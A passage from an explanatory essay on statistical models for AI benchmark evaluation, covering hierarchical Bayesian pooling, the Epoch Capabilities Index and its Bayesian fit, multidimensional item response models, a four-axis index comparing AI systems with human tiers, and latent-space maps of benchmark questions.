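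With little data, the assumed spread between domains would matter far more. The first HiBayES example gives the standard deviation between domains a prior that puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 logits. The fitted gap between coding and reasoning is still about 1.8 logits, because thousands of answers outweighed the prior. If a domain had only 20 questions, half of them answered correctly, and the standard deviation were 0.1, the weight on the domain's own data would be about 0.05, so the estimate would mostly repeat the overall mean. A small evaluation that uses HiBayES is therefore worth rerunning with a wider prior.

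The third example is closer to the intended use. It covers four systems on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty, with up to about ten repeats per task at each setting. The 11,650 observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones would, because systems mostly solved a task every time or never. An ordinary binomial model predicts more intermediate results. A beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of success vary beyond what the other terms predict, fitted better. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also found a better fit when they added this feature to a hierarchical Rasch model of a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

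The GAIA model also estimated the effect of reasoning effort, the amount of computation a system uses before it answers. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped OpenAI's o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Pooling is useful here because separate estimates for each system and level would rest on far fewer tasks.

None of the three examples checks the estimates against known true values. A simple test would be to keep only 20 of the 6,768 reasoning answers, refit the model and compare the estimate with the full result. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* partly addresses this by comparing four methods as the amount of data changes, using models implemented in HiBayES. Its hierarchical estimates of the reasoning effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap,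 which resamples whole groups of results. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that relies heavily on its prior will change little when data are removed, even if the prior is wrong.

One of the framework's decision rules is risky with small samples. Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies wholly inside the wider one. Suppose one system gets 5 of 10 questions right, with an interval of roughly 23% to 77%, and another gets 700 of 1,000, with an interval of 67% to 73%. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, even though the first system has answered too few questions to tell. It is safer to compute the posterior distribution of the difference between the systems and check how much of it falls within a margin the evaluator considers negligible.

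Partial pooling doesn't require Bayesian statistics. Zhu's regression calibration estimates τ² by subtraction and needs no prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a frequentist toolkit for small evaluations, but acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods. The two approaches tend to agree when there are many groups. With only two domains or four systems, the data contain very little information about the variance between groups, so a Bayesian fit relies heavily on its prior.

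## The case for one common capability scale

The best-known scale for AI systems, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), leaves out most of the full model's structure. It has no family term, release-date trend or pooling of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed the scale with researchers at Google DeepMind and updates it regularly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Google DeepMind paid for the paper and makes some of the systems on the scale, but Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product to which it holds full rights.

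### Why join the benchmarks

A benchmark can only compare systems that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which OpenAI's first GPT and the much better GPT-2 would both score 0%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Because systems improve so quickly, their scores are in the useful middle range of any one test only briefly, and no single benchmark shows a long-run trend.

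Still, benchmarks of different difficulty do overlap. In scores listed by Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 58% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini got 87% and 20%. Scores on the easier test are nearing the maximum just as scores on the harder one start to differ between systems, and the results of systems that took both show how much the tests differ in difficulty. A chain of such overlaps can connect the tests of 2019 with those of 2025, as system A linked two tests in the earlier example.

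The Rosetta Stone method needs only existing benchmark scores, and the fit takes a few seconds. Other long-run measures need more data or more assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given success rate, which requires timing people on the tasks. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena need a steady supply of human votes. Some earlier work on combining benchmarks assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute within a family of systems.

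Leaving out release dates is an advantage when the aim is to measure progress. In the full model, the trend term pulls a sparsely tested system's estimated ability towards the value its release date predicts, so part of any trend in the estimates comes from the term itself. Ho and colleagues fitted their model without dates, and their ability estimates still rise roughly in a straight line over time.

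### The original fit, step by step

Ho and colleagues used Epoch's collection of benchmark results. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and took the rest from outside sources, whose prompts and tools vary. Ho and colleagues excluded systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and systems run with software built for one benchmark. Their main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse. That left 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which covers 19% of the possible system-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per system on average. Where a system had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, they kept the highest, which slightly favours systems tested in many ways.

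The equation is the 2PL with a whole benchmark as the item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C is the ability of system m, which Epoch calls capability, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, with more variation giving a flatter curve. The model has no guessing floor, so its predicted score for a very weak system is near 0% even on a four-option multiple-choice test.

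The fitted parameters minimise the sum of squared gaps between observed and predicted scores. The gaps are measured in percentage points rather than logits, so an error of five points counts the same at 50% as at 95%, and a score of exactly 100% can be used without adjustment.

Setting WinoGrande's slope to 1 fixes the unit of the scale. Shifting all abilities and difficulties after the fit so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0 fixes the scale's zero. The 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 parameters, or 253 after these two constraints. There are about five scores for each parameter, which isn't many.

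The fit also includes an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the quantity being minimised and so pulls the estimates towards zero. This zero is not WinoGrande's difficulty, because the scale is shifted to that point only after the fit. If the penalty covers abilities and difficulties equally, it is smallest when their combined average is zero, so it shrinks every system towards a common centre that depends mostly on the 179 systems. If it also covers the slopes, it makes the curves flatter.

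This resembles pooling towards one global mean, except that Ho and colleagues set the strength to 0.1 by default instead of estimating it from the data.

How far the penalty pulls a system's estimated capability towards the centre depends on where its scores lie. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of squares and a system has taken four benchmarks with slopes of 3. With the benchmark parameters held fixed, the system keeps about 96% of its distance from the centre if all four scores are near 50%, but only about 45% if they are all near 95%. The curve is so flat near the ceiling that changing the capability estimate barely changes the predicted scores, so the penalty has more influence on the estimate.

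### How well it predicts

The fitted rankings broadly match the experience of people who use the systems, with GPT-5 above o3, for example, but that is a weak check. Predicting held-out scores is a better one. In ten-fold cross-validation, the logistic model explained about 86% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.864), with a typical error of about 10 percentage points (mean squared error = 0.0098).

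Part of that R² comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which are so large that predicting each benchmark's average score for every system would already explain much of the variance. A more relevant test is how well ability predicts which systems do better on the same benchmark, where the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These are good results for a single number per system, although they were calculated on the same scores used to fit the model.

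Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fit about as well, with an R² of 0.868. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either shape, even though the two can imply quite different abilities for systems that score near 0% or 100% on a benchmark.

The check against outside data uses METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues took the systems that appear in both datasets, fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. The fitted relation is

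time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

which gives about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and about 3 hours for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (C = 2.65). Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Scores on GPQA Diamond gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but with only around ten systems.

This is decent evidence that the scale captures something beyond the benchmarks used to build it. But the combined scale shared only about 26 systems with METR's data, so the test group had around ten. Time horizons and abilities have also both risen quickly since 2023, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. A harder test would be predicting time horizons among systems released within a few months of each other.

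Other checks test whether the results depend on arbitrary choices. Changing the anchor benchmark rescales the abilities. This would only relabel the axis if there were no penalty, but it makes the penalty larger or smaller and so can change the fit. The estimates moved very little when Ho and colleagues tried other anchors. Dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times also barely changed the median rate of progress, from 0.55 to 0.54 units a year.

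They also looked for signs that developers tune their systems to well-known tests. They estimated abilities separately on benchmarks where at least one major developer had published a score and on benchmarks where none had. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. With only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

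### The Bayesian version

Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare systems directly. The change probably dates from the autumn of 2026, since Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, still described it as new on 17 November.

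The old uncertainty estimates needed replacing because they didn't correspond to any particular probability. In the 2025 paper, an error bar shows how far one parameter has to move before the loss rises by 5%. The Bayesian fit instead produces thousands of joint draws of all the parameters, each compatible with the scores. Epoch AI publishes the mean of a system's draws as its index value, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two systems, an analyst can subtract one system's value from the other's in every draw and count how often the difference is positive. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, which ignores errors that affect both systems.

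The logistic curve is unchanged, but the treatment of noise is new. Observed scores follow a beta distribution, which covers values strictly between 0 and 1. Its mean μ is the score the curve predicts, and its standard deviation is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. In logits, the noise grows from roughly 0.4 at 50% to 0.7 at 90%, whereas Zhu's model kept it constant.

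| Parameter | Prior | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, C | Flat from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty, D | Flat from −50 to 50, with all difficulties summing to zero | None |
| Slope, α | Log-normal, with a spread learned from the data and a geometric mean of 1 | Partial |
| Noise, σ_b | Log-normal, with a centre and spread learned from the data, cut off at 0.5 | Partial |

The model partially pools the slopes and the noise. If a benchmark has few scores, its slope moves towards those of the other benchmarks, and its noise estimate can't collapse to zero the way it did in Zhu's first fit. Unlike Zhu's single σ, Epoch's hierarchical prior still lets a noisy benchmark count for less.

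Abilities, by contrast, have a flat prior. Epoch states that it assumes nothing about how ability relates to release date, organisation or compute. A system's estimate is therefore not pulled towards the average of its family, its release month or the whole table. The shrinkage weight from the previous section is effectively 1, so unexpected leaps and lucky results both keep their full size.

Epoch instead handles weak evidence with an entry rule. A system needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization, and once it qualifies, all its scores count. The rule excludes systems whose scores lie mostly at the flat ends of the curves, but it is abrupt. A system with three such scores gets no index value, while one with four gets an unshrunken estimate, and only the interval indicates that the estimate may be imprecise.

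Ordinary sampling needed about 12,000 draws per chain because the abilities, difficulties and slopes are strongly correlated in the draws. Epoch now estimates these correlations in a short pilot run and then needs only 1,000 draws per chain. It says this change does not affect the results.

### Perfect scores and the effect of the switch

The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999. Tim H objects that the index is sensitive to this adjustment for scores of 100%. The objection is mathematically plausible. Suppose a system's other results imply an expected score of 95% on a benchmark with noise of 0.1, but it scores 100%. If the limit were 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the perfect score would pull the system's estimated ability upwards about 66% more strongly. Under the old least-squares fit, the same change would make a difference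 of about 2%. The new method handles noise better overall, but it is more sensitive to the arbitrary choice of limit. Since the strongest systems are the most likely to get perfect scores, Epoch should probably publish the index under several limits.

It is hard to tell from published values how far the switch itself moved each system, because Epoch AI refits the whole table whenever new results arrive, and a system's value can change even if nobody has retested it. The table below gives an idea of how much values move anyway. It converts abilities from the 2025 paper to the index scale, using the paper's figures for GPT-5 with high effort and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as anchors, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points. The last two columns are values that Epoch AI listed in September 2026.

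| System | Ability in the paper | Converted | September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The conversion is approximate because the reasoning settings may not match exactly. Still, differences of one or two points between editions of the scale are evidently normal, so a change of that size after the switch isn't necessarily due to the Bayesian method. To isolate the method's effect, an analyst would have to fit both methods to the same table of scores.

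### Turning an index value into a score

An index value means little without a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
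| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A system at 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both tests. Multiplying by the slopes gives 0.37 logits on WeirdML and 0.97 on ARC-AGI, which the logistic function converts to expected scores of 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

ARC-AGI, the steeper test, is much more informative in the middle of its range. Around a score of 50%, an error of five percentage points shifts the implied ability by about 2.5 index points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI. If the two tests were equally noisy, one ARC-AGI score in that range would be as informative as about seven WeirdML scores.

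ARC-AGI also saturates sooner than WeirdML. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index value of 166, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. With the slopes above, that eight-point difference corresponds to a rise from 84% to 91% on WeirdML, but only from 98.7% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI.

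Epoch AI says that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. This is true for strong systems, but easier benchmarks provide most of the information about a weak system that scores near zero on every hard test.

### Why two systems have no interval

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 to keep the numbers in a convenient range. It does this separately in every draw, using

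index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

The index fixes its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, in every draw, so their intervals have no width. Suppose that in one draw Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw ability of 1.0, GPT-5 has 2.0 and a third system has 2.5. The third system's index value is then 160. If the three abilities in another draw are 1.1, 1.9 and 2.5, its value is 165.

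Epoch's measurements of the two anchor systems are imperfect. The formula transfers that uncertainty to the intervals of all other systems, which describe each system's position relative to the anchors. If the raw gap between the anchors is uncertain, the effect grows with distance from them, so it is larger for Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 than for a system at 152.

A 10-point difference on the index corresponds to the same change in logits on a given benchmark anywhere on the scale. As a rough guide, Epoch AI notes that when the index was launched, a 5-point gain was associated with about a doubling of METR's time horizon.

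### Is capability one number?

A single number cannot show that a system is excellent at coding and poor at reading images. Ho and colleagues accept this and say outright that their assumption of one ability per system is false. They defend it as the simplest version of a method that few people had tried, and they wanted to see whether that version would already be informative. They argue that it is, since one ability per system predicts most benchmark scores well. Epoch AI makes the same defence in its plain-language summary, where it calls the assumption over-simplified but still useful. Ho and colleagues also report departures from the pattern, such as Claude systems doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and invite others to build versions with several abilities.

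A single capability scale is reasonable for comparisons across years, because systems improved at nearly everything between 2023 and 2025. But that broad improvement also makes the scale's good fit weaker evidence about close competitors. If every skill rises over time, scores on different benchmarks will correlate strongly even when systems released at the same time have quite different strengths.

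The margins at the top are small compared with those differences. In the 2025 paper, the ten strongest systems were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly five index points. In the middle of WeirdML's range, that gap corresponds to about 10 percentage points, the same as the model's typical error in predicting a single hidden score. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error, but systems with nearly equal index values can still score very differently on an individual benchmark. In Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Grok-3 mini was less than one index point above Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, compared with Claude's 58%.

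The single number also depends on which benchmarks are in the table. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the scale, even though no question or answer had changed. They suggest choosing or weighting the benchmarks to suit the purpose. This is sensible, but different users could then get different rankings from the same method.

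Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone choosing a system to write code would do better to use the specialised index.

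## The case for several abilities

A single scale fails when it includes both people and AI systems. Crowd workers solve about 77% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, and science and engineering graduates solve 98%. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people with doctoral training in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI systems show the reverse pattern. If we treat the graduates and the skilled non-experts as one group, even a system that scores 60% on both tests beats that group on GPQA Diamond and loses to it on ARC-AGI. Every slope in the 2PL model is positive, so whoever has the higher ability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. The model therefore cannot produce both results with any choice of difficulties and slopes.

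The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, ran into this problem when it added human scores to the one-dimensional model of Ho and colleagues. With all the benchmarks included, the average person ranked above experts with doctorates. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests and puzzles, which have high difficulty estimates in the model because AI systems do badly on them, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests. When the Lab dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks, the groups fell into the expected order. It also tried keeping every benchmark and filling some gaps with plausible human scores. Most expert groups then moved back above the average person, who still ranked too high, and the Lab thought missing data probably explained the remaining error. More data would help to order the human groups, but it wouldn't help with the 60% system, which has already taken both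 tests.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, a 2026 paper, argues instead that one ability may dominate language models' scores on very different tests, because the models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect people to fit the same scale. Epoch's analysis also found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", among AI systems alone.

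### Abilities that add and abilities that multiply

A multidimensional item response model gives each system several abilities and each item a separate weight, or loading, for each ability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write the logistic version as

P = σ(aⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + aⱼ₂θᵢ₂ + … + dⱼ).

With one ability this is the 2PL, and the intercept d equals −ab. The model is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A non-compensatory model gives each ability its own curve and multiplies the results:

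P = σ(aⱼ₁(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁)) × σ(aⱼ₂(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)) × …

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil needs to handle both fractions and equations, and great skill at one doesn't make up for lacking the other. The table below compares the compensatory and non-compensatory forms on an item with slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0.

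| System | First ability | Second ability | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| Uneven | 3 | −1 | 88% | 26% |
| Very uneven | 6 | −1 | 99% | 27% |

The compensatory model gives the balanced and uneven systems the same probability of success. In the non-compensatory model, a system with a second ability of −1 never has more than a 27% chance of success, however strong its first ability is.

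On average, the two forms fit the same data about equally well, so it is easy to choose the wrong one. Tamano and colleagues show that fitting a compensatory model to non-compensatory data underestimates the stronger skill of test-takers with uneven skills, and slightly overestimates both skills of people near the average. In the table, the compensatory model predicts that the uneven system will pass 88% of the time. If it actually passes 26% of the time, the fit accounts for the failures by lowering its estimated abilities. Simulations by Tamano and colleagues also found that allowing for the wrong form barely changes the variance of the item parameters, so the error bars would hardly reflect the mistake.

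Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared compensatory and non-compensatory models on 1,040 planning problems. With two abilities, the non-compensatory model had a prediction loss of 0.325 on held-out answers, against 0.353 for the compensatory model and 0.357 for a model with a single ability. One ability, which they call operational reasoning, is checking individual actions and their immediate results. It improved with larger systems and longer reasoning. The other, working out which states a plan can reach, hardly improved.

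The comparison is unfair to the compensatory model, though, because Huang and colleagues fixed all its loadings at 1. The two abilities therefore enter every prediction only as the sum θ₁ + θ₂, which acts as a single ability. A compensatory model with free loadings would have been a fairer comparison. Their result supports having more than one planning ability better than it supports multiplying them.

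Non-compensatory models are also hard to fit. With four abilities, a non-compensatory model has four slopes and four difficulties for each item, while a compensatory model has four loadings and one intercept. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports that non-compensatory models failed to converge on a physics test.

### Why the axes can turn

A model with several abilities has an identification problem that a model with a single ability doesn't have. Suppose a system has a mathematics ability of 2 and a coding ability of 1, and that one benchmark depends only on mathematics and another only on coding. We could describe the system equally well by the sum and the difference of its abilities, each divided by √2.

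| | Mathematics and coding | General ability and tilt |
|---|---|---|
| The system's abilities | 2 and 1 | 2.12 and 0.71 |
| Loadings of the mathematics benchmark | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Loadings of the coding benchmark | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Logit on the mathematics benchmark | 2 | 2 |
| Logit on the coding benchmark | 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions predict the same scores, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) gives the general rule that predictions stay the same if every system's list of abilities is multiplied by an invertible matrix H and every item's loadings by the transpose of H⁻¹. The two matrices cancel when the model combines loadings with abilities.

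In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs fits a multidimensional model to 4,493 pupils' answers to 20 reading questions. The software first returned mostly negative loadings, as if better readers got more questions wrong. Rotating the axes changed the first question's loadings from −1.90 and −0.50 to 1.13 and 1.61 without changing any predicted probability.

One way to stop the rotation is to decide in advance which abilities each item measures and set the other loadings to zero. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) links mathematics questions to 35 abilities this way and estimates those abilities for 41 systems. The model was tested on pairs of questions left out of the fit, one that a system got right and one that it got wrong. Within a benchmark, it gives the question the system got right a higher probability of success 80% to 89% of the time. These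 predictions are good, but a model with a single ability and a difficulty for each question would also predict many answers, and 41 systems are very few for telling 35 abilities apart.

The alternative is to let the loadings vary freely, rotate the axes until each item has only a few large loadings, and then name the axes. Paquin and Jain object that such axes are products of the analysis, not hypotheses the data could reject. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an exploratory fit of this kind showed that one dimension was too few for a set of safety tests, but it could not show what the additional dimensions represented.

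*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, is a more encouraging case. It uses answers from 100 open-weight systems to over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 fitted the model without specifying what each benchmark was for and found two abilities, which it called safety and general reasoning. It found them again when it repeated the analysis. Scores on BBQ, which is supposed to test for social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Scores on HarmBench correlated at −0.90 with safety. The sign is presumably negative because the direction of an axis, like its angle, is arbitrary.

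BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a system does about equally well on every question in a benchmark. That method ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so a one-ability model might have beaten it too. The plain benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking systems on randomly held-out questions. Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

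### The four-axis index

In September 2026 the Lab published an index with four abilities, or axes, in which an item is a whole benchmark. It starts from Barry's Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and keeps the puzzles that the Lab had dropped from its one-scale version. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where c is a guessing floor that the Lab fixes for each benchmark. All loadings are positive. That rules out the "tilt" axis in the earlier example, but a smaller turn can still survive if every benchmark draws on several abilities. The Lab tried a non-compensatory version, which did not converge, and an intermediate one, which converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse.

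The test-takers include AI systems and nine tiers of humans: average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, a committee of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. Only about 6% of the table is filled in, so the model has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes.

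The Lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is a hard ordering of the human tiers on every axis. For example, domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists, and a committee at least as good as its members. The ordering does not fix the size of the gaps, and some pairs, such as top performers and expert committees, have no set order. The second is a soft prior that each release in a family improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed. A release can still be rated below its predecessor if its scores are bad enough. The Lab ties versions of a system with different reasoning effort to the same release but does not rank them against each other.

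The Lab compared versions using leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each score from all the others. The figures are differences in total log predictive density (higher is better) over the scores for which the comparison is reliable.

| Version | Sets of axes found | Difference from the final version |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
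| Four axes, no added assumptions | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Most of the gain over the one-dimensional version comes from the extra axes. The human ordering doesn't measurably improve prediction, so the family prior accounts for the remaining 107 or so. The one-dimensional version also has to account for the human scores and puzzles that the Lab already knew it would fit poorly. But the table contains only about fifty human scores, so much of the 1,000 probably reflects differences among AI systems.

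The Lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely.

| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Leading AI systems, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA science subsets, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Reaching skilled generalists |
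| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ | Below people, but untested |

The forecasts extrapolate the record on each axis at its recent rate of improvement, which the Lab measures over a year and a half. At those rates, AI systems would match domain experts on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028, and would surpass expert committees on Agentic Capabilities by mid-2027.

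These comparisons rest on few human scores. Domain experts have no scores on the three puzzle benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence. The ordering puts them at or above the skilled generalists, and the model's other assumptions determine the size of the gap. The three benchmarks that define the Agentic axis have no human scores, so the estimated date when AI passes expert committees depends on the ordering and on how other tests load on that axis.

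The science result is odd in a different way, because the fit places every AI system since 2023 above all the human tiers, whereas the earlier index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did not put AI systems ahead of domain experts until 2025. A likely reason is the weight of WMDP, on which experts scored 43% in chemistry and the best AI system scored 81%. The Lab says the science axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

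The Legacy QA axis is of little use for assessing current AI systems. No leading system released since mid-2024 has taken the eight benchmarks that define the axis most purely, and most of the last systems to take them already scored about 90%. Current leading systems' positions on the axis therefore come from the prior, and the Lab leaves the axis out of its forecasts. Running the old benchmarks on new systems would be a cheap way to measure their positions.

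### Two solutions from the same scores

All ten runs of the final version produced the same axes, but four placed the human tiers differently. On average, those four placed the tiers 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities, 1.58 higher on Legacy QA and 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence. They also moved 18 older or small AI systems on the Agentic axis, but not the leading ones.

This changes the forecasts by a few months to several years. In the four-run solution, AI systems are about to pass every human tier on agentic tasks but remain below the average person on Fluid Intelligence. The Lab bases its headline dates on the solution that the other six runs reached. The larger number of runs is a weak reason to prefer that solution, because it depends partly on where the runs start and doesn't measure how probable the solution is. The Lab reports that both solutions explain the scores equally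 well, so the uncertainty is at least as wide as the range between the two sets of dates.

### When the prior expects progress

The family prior can also build some of the trend into the ability estimates before anyone fits a trend line to them. In an invented example, the prior for the gain has a mean of 1.0 a year and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a new system comes out a year after a predecessor whose ability we know exactly. Based on the new system's scores alone, the estimated gain is only 0.2. With a standard error of 0.2 on that estimate, the combined estimate is 0.45. With a standard error of 0.6, it is 0.84, and most of the apparent progress comes from the prior.

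The Lab restricts its forecasts to systems whose ability on an axis has a standard deviation below 0.33, plus some leading releases that it adds by hand. This filter doesn't fully solve the problem because a narrow prior also makes the standard deviation small. In the example with few scores, the standard deviation would be about 0.27, so the system would pass.

A prior of this kind can hide a slowdown because the expected gain grows with the time between releases, which pulls estimates toward steady progress where the scores provide little evidence. The Lab says that extending the recent trend seems reasonable because leading systems show no sign of decelerating, but a deceleration would take time to appear in the fit. The risk is greatest for new systems with few scores, which also have the most influence on the end of the trend line.

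The assumption is still sensible for estimating abilities. New releases usually are better, and the gain of about 107 in cross-validation suggests that the prior is informative. But cross-validation leaves out one score at a time, often with the system's other scores and its successors still in the table, so it does not test whether the trend continues. A direct check would keep the links between neighbouring releases, set the expected gain to zero and measure how much the slopes fall. The Lab also proposes fitting the model to an older snapshot and comparing its forecasts with later releases, which would test the whole procedure.

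### A map instead of axes

The latent space item response model (LSIRM) avoids naming axes by placing systems and items on a shared map. Here an item is a single question. The model adds a distance to the Rasch equation:

logit P = θᵢ − bⱼ − ‖zᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where z is the system's position, w is the question's position, and the last term is the straight-line distance between them. If θ − b is 2, a system at distance 1 from the question has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and one at distance 3 has a 27% chance. Turning or reflecting the map changes no distances, so only the relative positions mean anything.

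In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mapped 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks, in two dimensions. They wanted to find out why models with similar average scores succeed on different questions.

Much of the pattern was related to the answer key. Questions from the same task often sat close together if they had the same correct answer. In a task about following directions, the 145 questions whose answer is "No" formed one group and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed another. In a logic task called Web of Lies, the system BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the opposite. An analyst who fitted several abilities to these answers could easily find an axis that separates the two systems and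 mistake it for a skill.

The scoring method also affects the pattern. In a separate test on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues gave systems identical prompts and scored either the option's letter or its full text. Scoring the letter increased clustering among questions with the same correct answer by 0.063, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect grouping (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). The letter is much shorter than the text, which may explain part of the difference.

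Luo and colleagues then gave each system a separate effect for each correct answer. This reduced the clustering of Yes/No questions from 0.96 to 0.37, or to 0.11 when the effects could differ between tasks. It also changed the rankings a lot. The total scores of a version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers. Removing the estimated answer effects from the scores lowered Phi from 396th to 814th and raised DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

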